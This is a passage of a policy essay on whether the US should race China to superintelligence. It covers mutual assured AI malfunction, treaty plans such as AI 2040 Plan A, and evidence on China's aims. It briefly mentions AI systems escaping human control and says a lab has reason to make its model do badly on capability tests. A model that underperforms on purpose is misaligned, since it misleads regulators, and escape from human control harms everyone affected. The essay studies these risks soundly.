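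Victory might also be short-lived. According to an article in Lawfare, competitors copy and reverse-engineer AI so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what supporters of racing would do after beating China by a year or two. If they did nothing, China would catch up, and the race would only have given both countries AGI sooner. To prevent that, they would have to use their lead to coerce China, as Aschenbrenner's proposed deal implicitly does. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* compares this to the atomic bomb, which gave the United States great influence but then led to an arms race. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two.

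Even if the United States wins, keeps control of its system and avoids a war, whoever runs the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would make a coup far more likely to succeed, and they think American democracy would probably not survive a US victory. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order. For an AI army to provide the same check, it would need to put the constitution above its operators' instructions. Designing such a system takes legal and political thought as well as engineering, and a fast, secret race leaves little room for that work.

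Obedient machines could help an American president stay in power by policing cities and arresting judges. This fear may be too pessimistic, since presidents have controlled enough nuclear weapons to destroy any country for generations and none has used them to stay in office, but nuclear weapons are no use for either task. Rendall and colleagues raise the same danger against Aschenbrenner, who fears permanent dictatorship but would create an American monopoly on AI that could empower a dictator at home. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment, so it may not use a lead over China to improve safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes it would.

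The danger to democracy at home also weakens the moral case for racing, because people in other countries have little reason to welcome a democracy's victory if the country does not remain a democracy afterward. As Katzke and Futerman say, these arguments do not count against wanting an ordinary lead in technology.

### If the rival races anyway

The most serious reply is that a rival may race regardless. In every version of the payoff table, holding back alone is the worst outcome. An American pause would not protect Americans from a Chinese system that escaped human control, so much of the danger would remain, and the chance of Chinese domination would rise.

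Tan (2025) formalizes this reply in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A catastrophe would ruin both countries whoever caused it, so the expected harm is the same whether a country deploys first or waits, and it drops out of the comparison. Each country then decides based only on its fear of coming second. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which rational competitors release systems even though they expect the release to do more harm than good. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the same phrase to Washington and Beijing today. The result depends on the assumptions that holding back would not make the catastrophe less likely and that coming second is almost worthless.

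Tan describes a race already under way and distinguishes it from the choice countries face before a race begins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly address that earlier choice. They explicitly take no stand on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think this scenario is unrealistic, because no country is bound to race and each can influence the other.

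In July 2025 they saw several signs that no race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers published many of the best models for anyone to download. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which is odd for a government intent on racing. These signs are better evidence of the present situation than of what either government would do once AGI looked close.

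If no race has begun, preparing to win one could start it. American racing would suggest to Chinese leaders that winning would give a decisive advantage and that mutual restraint is hopeless, so they would race too, as in any security dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the case for racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way.

Whether American restraint would lead China to hold back depends on how Chinese leaders rank the outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, China races whatever the United States does. If Chinese leaders value racing alone no more than mutual restraint, however, China gains by racing only if the United States races too, so American choices matter. The belief that China will race is therefore self-fulfilling only if Chinese leaders already doubt the benefits of winning or seriously fear the technology. If they think that AI is easy to control and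 that the first to build AGI will rule the world, they will race even if Americans revise their own ranking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose using deterrence, agreements and inspections to change such a government's mind.

Racing isn't always the right response, even to a determined rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation in which the leading country fears catastrophe enough to pause even though the country behind keeps racing. Whether restraint is the better choice depends heavily on how much worse extinction is than defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that it may be much worse, but leave this out of their tables. If they included it, holding back alone could rank above a mutual race, provided that a second racer added enough to the danger. A country would then do better to hold back even if its rival was certain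 to race.

Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten humanity's survival. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. A government that cares only about the state's survival regards those two outcomes as equally bad, so it chooses to build because that carries the lower risk.

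Most people do not regard loss of control and Chinese domination as equally bad. Suppose that loss of control means extinction, and that China would also lose control one time in ten. Building then carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction, while holding back carries a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese domination. On these figures, building is the better choice only if extinction is less than 2.25 times as bad as domination.

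The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view to the government in the example. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman do not rely on this view, because they think self-interest is enough to stop a race. That may be true if each government can expect the other to hold back, but in their example the United States cannot count on that, so it is in its interest to build.

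## The case for holding both sides back, by threat or by treaty

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States builds superintelligence because it cannot count on China to hold back. Some people who oppose dominance by anyone want to remove that excuse. Under one proposal, each government would threaten to wreck the other's project. Under others, the two governments, or the companies, would agree on limits.

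### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the threat "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear powers. A state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Rivals would escalate in steps, starting with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then moving to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the racing state a chance to back down.

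The paper both forecasts that governments will behave this way and recommends that they make the arrangement stable. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps and estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China will then delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a one in four chance of happening.

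The threat works only if each government can see enough of the other's research to know when to act, the data centres remain vulnerable to attack, and both governments believe that a rival's superintelligence would endanger their survival. The data centres are vulnerable today. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too big and hot to bury easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax.

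Keeping each side able to sabotage the other's AI projects would require some strange policies. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where a rival can wreck them with less loss of life, and should not want the tightest cybersecurity. Aschenbrenner wants the reverse. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly want the reverse too, because their strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and it is hard to leave systems open to Chinese intelligence while keeping everyone else out.

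Critics mainly object that nobody knows when to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", when a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human help. David Abecassis answers in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that a state can approach this line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Events have supported his argument, since Amodei thinks the intelligence explosion has already begun, but nobody can name the day it started.

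Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. But a vague threat works best when the offence is easy to see. Everyone would notice a power grid failure, whereas nobody outside a laboratory would notice its research going from 80 to 90 per cent automated.

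Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spying could start the process, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but spies would have to judge what a model can do when its own developers often cannot predict it.

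It is also unclear whether sabotage would stop a determined state. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. Engineers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both but stopped neither. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the think tank RAND, doubt that the threat would deter anyone even if the attacks worked. A state would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it destroyed, so it may as well race.

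Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. That state must spend money and time protecting its data centres, it may choose less alarming methods, and if it continues despite repeated warnings, its rivals will know what it intends. All of this may be true, but these effects only slow the state and reveal its intentions. To deter it, its rivals must threaten to destroy more than the AI project, which moves them closer to general war.

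Such a threat might also invite retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might not carry out its threat. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and near-certain retaliation, and find each one missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong test, because MAIM depends on stopping a project early and needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker.

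That reply concedes the most worrying difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. He, Rehman and Mueller had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and may misread what it sees.

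Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that the temptation to strike comes from superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. Governments could reduce it by discussing their red lines, warning each other before they escalate and opening their data centres to inspectors. If they did, the parts of MAIM that most resemble a treaty would account for most of the reduction.

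Mazarr would drop the threats and have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI. He also wants the United States to disperse and harden its data centres and avoid falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one country control. If it arrives suddenly instead, a country seeking dominance would want hardened data centres too.

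### Is the threat better than the race?

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state that seeks total dominance is the coercive one.

The comparison with self-defence is only partly convincing. Most people think you may strike someone who is about to attack you, but they are much less willing to let you strike someone who might later gain the ability to attack. A country with superintelligence could attack, but it might not want to, and a laboratory trying to cure cancer may look the same from outside as one planning a conquest. The danger of losing control of AI is a better reason for stopping another country's project. A man who stores leaking explosives in a block of flats may mean no harm, but his neighbours may still stop him. Likewise, an escaped AI system would threaten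 other countries even if its makers were peaceful.

Corrupting a rival's AI training run costs its owners money, while a missile strike on a data centre kills the people inside and may cut off hospitals that use the same servers. Delaney's list of possible attacks also includes assassinating AI researchers and setting off nuclear explosions at high altitude, which would destroy electronics across the United States. A right to corrupt a training run does not include a right to set off those explosions. Yet the milder attacks may persuade a determined racer to stop only if it fears the more severe ones.

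A state that threatens to attack its rival's AI projects also has to limit its own. China could not claim to be protecting a balance of power if it wrecked American projects while speeding up its own. Each state in a race claims a position that it would deny to the other, so a state that accepts the limit it enforces has a moral advantage over one that races. Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own work too.

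That advantage still might not justify the added risk of war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a race carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI, and that mutual threats would cut this to 4 per cent but add a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war. The threats are then worth making unless nuclear war is more than twice as bad as losing control. If they cut the risk only to 9 per cent, they are worth making only if nuclear war is less than a third as bad. Doubts about whether sabotage works are therefore moral doubts too, because a threat that hardly slows anyone adds a risk of war while barely reducing the risk of losing control.

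### What the agreements would limit

The most detailed plan for a treaty is "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the plan's scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, describes a plan in which each country declares its computing power and the whole world stops training new models, probably while existing models keep running. Training resumes after long negotiations. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes the plan's later stages, in which monitors would track 98.5 per cent of chips, using audited data centres called "whitesites". AI would advance rapidly in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade at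 the level of a human genius so that researchers could work on alignment. Companies would then deploy millions of such systems.

Plan A relies more on transparency than on bans. Its central rule, which *total research transparency would be nice* quotes, begins, "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." If one side dislikes what it sees, the two sides talk and may agree on a ban. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

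The plan slows the discovery of better algorithms but lets computing power grow. One commenter on its announcement would instead restrict the supply of computing power while algorithms improve, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. The authors also include a stricter "Plan S", a complete and lasting pause, which one of them says "might even be better". But they worry that a pause would collapse within years or decades, perhaps in a worse political climate, and that a long one would give secret projects time to succeed.

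The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is closer to Plan S. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would reach systems already in use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Either ban would need a Chinese counterpart to hold both sides back, because American law cannot bind Chinese laboratories.

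On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed movable limits on AI instead of a ban. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

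Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. A company could then make its model much better at hacking or research while its perplexity barely changed.

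Each kind of limit can be evaded in a different way. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot determine from the count what a model can do. A test of a model's abilities measures the danger more directly, but the company has good reason to make its model do badly. A ban on dangerous traits requires someone to define those traits before they appear.

### Who gains from limits, and who enforces them

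The moral case for limits is that everyone shares the restraint and nobody has to submit to foreign rule. Limits would reduce the danger to people outside the two countries, who did not choose the race but would suffer from a lost war or an AI system that escaped human control. They would also give people time to decide what they want from AI.

Holding both sides back would delay AI's benefits. Suppose AI could prevent ten million deaths a year. A ten-year wait would then lose a hundred million lives, and to save more people now alive than it lost, it would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1.25 percentage points. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers," and Plan A would put genius-level systems to work before 2040, so it should lose fewer lives than a ten-year wait.

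These benefits depend on people keeping the agreement, and the common fear is that it would restrain only the honest. If monitors track 98.5 per cent of chips, a cheat who controlled all the rest would have about one sixty-sixth as much computing power as everyone else combined. The cheat would pose little threat while the others kept training, but could catch up if they stopped. This is one reason to resume training, as Plan A does.

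If all research were shared, a secret project could use everyone else's discoveries without sharing its own. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement, argues that somebody will probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would make spreading such knowledge a crime. One of the plan's authors replies that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant adds that if only the two governments saw the research, both could secretly run superintelligent systems, even though they are supposed to catch others who cheat.

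Enforcement would also give those governments a great deal of power. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes the most extreme version of this fear, but concedes that controls might have to spread. If consumer hardware production approached twice its present level, Plan A suggests that governments might cap and trade it, redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or both. Such rules could affect anyone who buys a computer, whereas rules for data centres affect a limited number of companies.

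*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more basic objection, that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what everyone is doing but includes no procedure for deciding what to forbid. Without one, whoever would lose least by leaving the agreement would probably make those decisions. Two governments that can inspect every laboratory and stop any project might also together hold much of the dominance that the plan denies to each of them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a similar criticism, that "clubs" of advanced states risk deepening the divide between themselves and everyone else.

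The two governments may not agree on terms at all, because a shared fear of losing control of AI does not settle who should be ahead when the slowdown ends. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

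A treaty may also need threats behind it. In a 2023 article, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to frontier AI and said participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not joined. Bombing a country for breaking a rule it never accepted is hard to distinguish from mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Force is easier to justify against a government that helped write the rule, agreed to the penalty and could have enforced the same terms against the attacker.

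## What China says it wants and whether it is racing

The plans for holding both countries back and the case for an American lead both depend on what the Chinese government wants. The plans need China's agreement, and the case for a lead assumes that China is already racing or soon will be. The government's public statements on AI have been fairly consistent since 2023, but they leave out most of what outsiders need to know about its spending, armed forces and attitude to AGI.

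### The official position

The basic text is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In it the government says that all countries have an equal right to build and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and objects to disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It wants open-source AI, more help for developing countries, and talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

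The ministry is less specific about safety. It wants a system for testing AI according to risk, and it wants developers to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It says AI should always remain under human control. It also says all countries, especially major ones, should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, but it does not propose banning any weapon.

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for "global dominance", China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The Chinese plan keeps the country's 2023 principles and adds practical proposals, such as building digital infrastructure in poorer countries. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

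China's domestic AI policy is mostly about adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer reports that the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. However, in the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", wording that Transformer considers cautious and uncommitted to any particular approach.

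Xi Jinping has added little detail. At the White House on 24 September 2026, he said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). He also called for "healthy" competition (Ruberry, *Xi calls for ‘healthy’ competition between China and US*, 2026) and spoke of a shared "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026). Chinese and US officials had already discussed AI at trade talks in New York four days earlier (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

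In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for "communication and coordination" against AI's security risks, according to Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence", the White House's current term for AI in general. Coordination goes a little further than the exchange of views Xi had suggested in September, but Xi still named no limit on what anyone may build. Trump had been less open to limits before the September talks. He wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) read as continued opposition to guardrails.

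Xi's demand that humans control AI is compatible with racing. Anyone who hopes to dominate the world with AI also hopes to control that AI, and a system that obeys a single general is under human control. The demand rules out AI that escapes human control, but it doesn't specify which humans should be in charge.

### The moral claims

The Chinese position contains a serious argument against dominance. AI may become as important to health and prosperity as electricity, and a country that happens to design the best chips has no obvious right to decide who else may have it. The ministry holds that other countries should not obstruct anyone who is developing AI, and should help those who can't do it alone. One can accept this without liking the Chinese government, because a patient in Chengdu has the same interest in a correct diagnosis as a patient in Chicago. Paul Triolo similarly complains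 in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that American policymakers dwell on what China might do with AGI and almost never count the benefits of AI to Chinese society, such as those in health care or green technology.

But a right to develop a technology has limits. A country's right to build power stations, for example, does not allow it to build an unsafe reactor next to its neighbour's border. Likewise, a right to develop AI does not include a right to build superintelligence if it might escape human control, and the ministry seems to concede this by insisting on human control. Equal rights are compatible with strict limits that bind every country equally, but not with Aschenbrenner's deal, in which China accepts safety rules from a country that has already won.

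On sovereignty, the ministry asks companies that provide AI abroad to obey local laws, and it opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems". A small country could use these principles to protect itself against a large one. But the principles concern equality between states, so they don't protect a citizen whose own government uses AI to watch her.

The objection to monopoly applies most directly to Amodei's alliance of democracies, an exclusive group that would restrict a rival's access to chips. The objection holds even if Americans behave well. If one country could disarm another at will, the weaker one would depend on the stronger one's restraint, even if the stronger one never acted. Aschenbrenner fears permanent dictatorship for much the same reason.

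These principles also suit China, which lags in advanced chips and so gains if nobody may withhold them. The Business Times notes that Beijing has criticised American export controls for constraining its companies. The principles may still be sound, but China has not always followed them when doing so was against its interests. Triolo recounts that by May 2025 it had retaliated against American controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers need for electric cars and electronics. He expected the bans to stop production at some car makers, who had no say in Washington's chip policy. The 2023 text condemns unilateral coercive measures without making an exception for retaliation.

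### Scientists who go further

Some Chinese scientists are more specific about the dangers than their government. In 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, joined Chinese and foreign colleagues in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes one of these red lines, that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The 2023 initiative sets no such limit on AI capabilities. Xi did endorse a definite limit on a different danger in November 2024, when he and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

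Others want China to put more effort into AGI. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed that China give AGI the priority it once gave to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. But Zhu doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. According to Transformer, he and Yao think that a general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world.

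A Chinese scientist can therefore share the American goal of building AGI while rejecting the American method. China's smaller data centres may reflect a shortage of chips or a belief that AGI will come by another route, so they are weaker evidence of a lack of interest in AGI than is commonly assumed.

### The case that China is not racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known case that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He does not dismiss the idea that such a race could matter. *The three main doctrines* quotes him as finding it plausible that AI will at some point allow the leading country to consolidate its advantage indefinitely.

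Early on, some Americans claimed for their own purposes that China was racing to build AGI. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch.

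The origin of a story doesn't settle whether it is true, so the sceptics also need evidence about China. Transformer provides a good deal of it. The government has made no concerted move to gather computing power in one place, which a state-led push for AGI on the American model would require. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which became valuable through widespread use. Even the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that is smarter than everyone.

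Graylin reads Chinese strategy similarly. He thinks the United States is investing heavily in an arms race, in which each side relies on secrecy and on denying technology to the other. China, in his view, increasingly competes to innovate and to get developers in other countries to build on its systems. Several countries can do well in that kind of contest, and it goes on indefinitely.

These sceptics have worked with or cited one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately. Transformer's article is based partly on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Triolo has written with Graylin, and Rendall and colleagues cite both Ó hÉigeartaigh and Triolo.

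Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race a fiction, whereas Triolo thinks American policy is creating one, and he calls it an apparently self-fulfilling prophecy. The US government justified its chip controls partly by pointing to military uses, but Triolo says the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian and have little or no connection to the armed forces. The controls gave those companies and Huawei, the Chinese technology giant, a strong reason to develop a domestic chip industry. Triolo adds that even Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, now more or less admits that the controls sped up Chinese progress.

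China announced its aim of leading the world in AI in 2017, five years before the United States introduced its export controls on chips, so the controls did not create that ambition. They may have made Beijing more determined to do without American chips.

Triolo also describes how China could start racing in earnest. About a dozen major developers compete in each country, and the NDRC approves AI data centres and tracks computing power. If the NDRC decided that only one or two companies still mattered in the contest, it could steer chips to them, and the American government could do the same. Triolo thought in 2025 that Chinese officials knew the American theory of decisive advantage but probably had not thought through its implications. If they came to believe it, and saw American companies nearing AGI with chips from Taiwan, they might take action against Taiwan that they would not otherwise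 consider.

In mid-2025 he said the two countries had about 24 months, until around mid-2027, to set up safeguards before a race to AGI became the main force behind AI development. He wanted official talks about AGI, looser controls on chips that run models, and places for Chinese companies in the industry's safety forums.

### Evidence that it is

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu have all said openly that they want AGI. *The three main doctrines* lists Alibaba alongside Meta as an established company aiming at superintelligence, and cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective.

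The amount of money behind such statements varies by company. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. That comparison makes China look weaker than it is, because Zhipu is a start-up. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. American companies are spending far more, but $53 billion is still a substantial commitment. Not all of it is aimed at AGI, since much of the equipment will serve ordinary customers, as it does in American data centres.

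State spending is harder to interpret. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Provinces and cities also subsidize AI, but no single figure covers what they spend. Even a complete total would not show whether the government wants AGI or more productive factories, since either goal could lead it to buy shares in chip makers and robotics companies. CSET's finding that China supports several technical routes to AGI is more informative because it concerns research on AGI itself.

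Some of China's decisions suggest that it is not rushing to reach AGI first. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. A government that cared above all about reaching AGI before the United States would want its laboratories to have every good chip they could get, but Beijing accepted a delay to help Chinese chip makers. It might still be preparing for a longer race, in which dependence on American suppliers would be a weakness.

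Military programmes are the hardest part to judge from outside. The Chinese government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that runs on a DeepSeek model. Triolo's point about civilian companies offers little reassurance here, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and an army can use them without any connection to the company. But a vehicle that drives itself is far from superintelligence, and armies would want one even if nobody believed in AGI.

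The Pentagon has been at least as open about wanting speed. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a position that is very nearly the definition of racing. Neither the 2023 initiative nor Xi's statements in the autumn of 2026 contain a similar claim, though Chinese generals may make one in private.

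Chinese interest in superintelligence seems to be growing. Even Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". AI Plus did not mention general AI, but the five-year plan included a line on it seven months later. That line is cautious and only weak evidence of a race, but it is a move in that direction.

A company's goals may differ from its government's. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" while OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to build AGI. The NDRC's comparison with electricity doesn't show that nobody in China is pursuing AGI, just as Krishnan's remark doesn't show that nobody in America is.

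Whether the Chinese government's aims matter depends on the danger. If Alibaba lost control of a powerful system, the harm would be the same whatever the government intended. But Chinese domination would require a government that wanted it and could use a company's technology to get it. Graylin thinks Beijing can direct its companies when it sees a critical national interest. If so, the government could take over a company's project without having planned one of its own.

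### The proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until the ministry issues a final list.

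The draft weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Rendall and colleagues cite the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race as a sign that no AI race has begun, but China is now creating such controls. Restricting technology is also one way to follow Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's second rule for a racing country, which is to slow its rival.

But the exemptions do not fit a bid for exclusive control, because a government that believed its best models would soon bring world domination would hardly let companies publish them under a simplified licence. The draft looks more like an attempt to keep valuable know-how in the country, make it harder for start-ups to move abroad, and gain something to trade away in talks about American chip controls. All three motives are compatible with ordinary economic rivalry. The licences would matter more if officials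 later came to see a particular model as a strategic weapon, because they could then block its release.

The proposal may also conflict with China's 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative*, depending on the purpose of the restrictions. The initiative accepts preventing misuse as a reason to hold back technology, but holding it back to gain leverage over another country would be the kind of barrier that China condemns when the United States creates it.

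### What would settle it

China's official statements cannot settle whether it is racing, because a racing government would also have good reason to make them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 per cent of racing governments and 95 per cent of non-racing governments would call for cooperation and human control. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should then be only 54 per cent confident that China is not racing.

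Costly choices are better evidence. If 30 per cent of racing governments would leave computing power divided among a dozen competing companies, and 90 per cent of the others would, then the same person should become 75 per cent confident on learning that China had left it divided. These are the choices to watch:

| Choice | What a race to AGI would look like | What a push for wide use would look like |
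|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state directs most advanced chips to one or two laboratories | Many companies and industries compete for chips |
| Foreign chips | Laboratories buy all they can get | The state favours domestic chips even when they are slower |
| The best models | Laboratories keep them secret | Companies publish or sell them |
| Leading researchers | Officials restrict their travel and publications | They move and publish fairly freely |
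| A failed safety test | The release goes ahead | The release waits |

For now, most of the public evidence fits the right-hand column better. Chinese companies still compete with one another for chips, and they still publish many of their best models. The evidence on safety is the least clear. In Paris in February 2025, China presented a network of safety organisations, and Triolo, who attended, says that it does advanced work on testing models. But he also reports that no leading Chinese developer attended a meeting in Singapore that year on priorities for safety research, and that the government's position on the issues remained unclear. It would help a great deal to know whether Chinese regulators have ever held back a powerful model because it failed a test, since racing means accepting less safety for speed.

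Chinese companies appear to be pursuing AGI with some help from a government that has other priorities. The fourth premise of the case for racing is that a rival is racing or is likely to. This evidence counts more against the claim that China is racing now than against the claim that it is likely to. Beijing could change its priorities quickly because the NDRC already knows where the computing power is. Foreign governments would probably notice a giant new data centre or a sudden flow of chips to one laboratory, but perhaps not until months after the decision behind it.

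## Whether the first to build advanced AI would dominate

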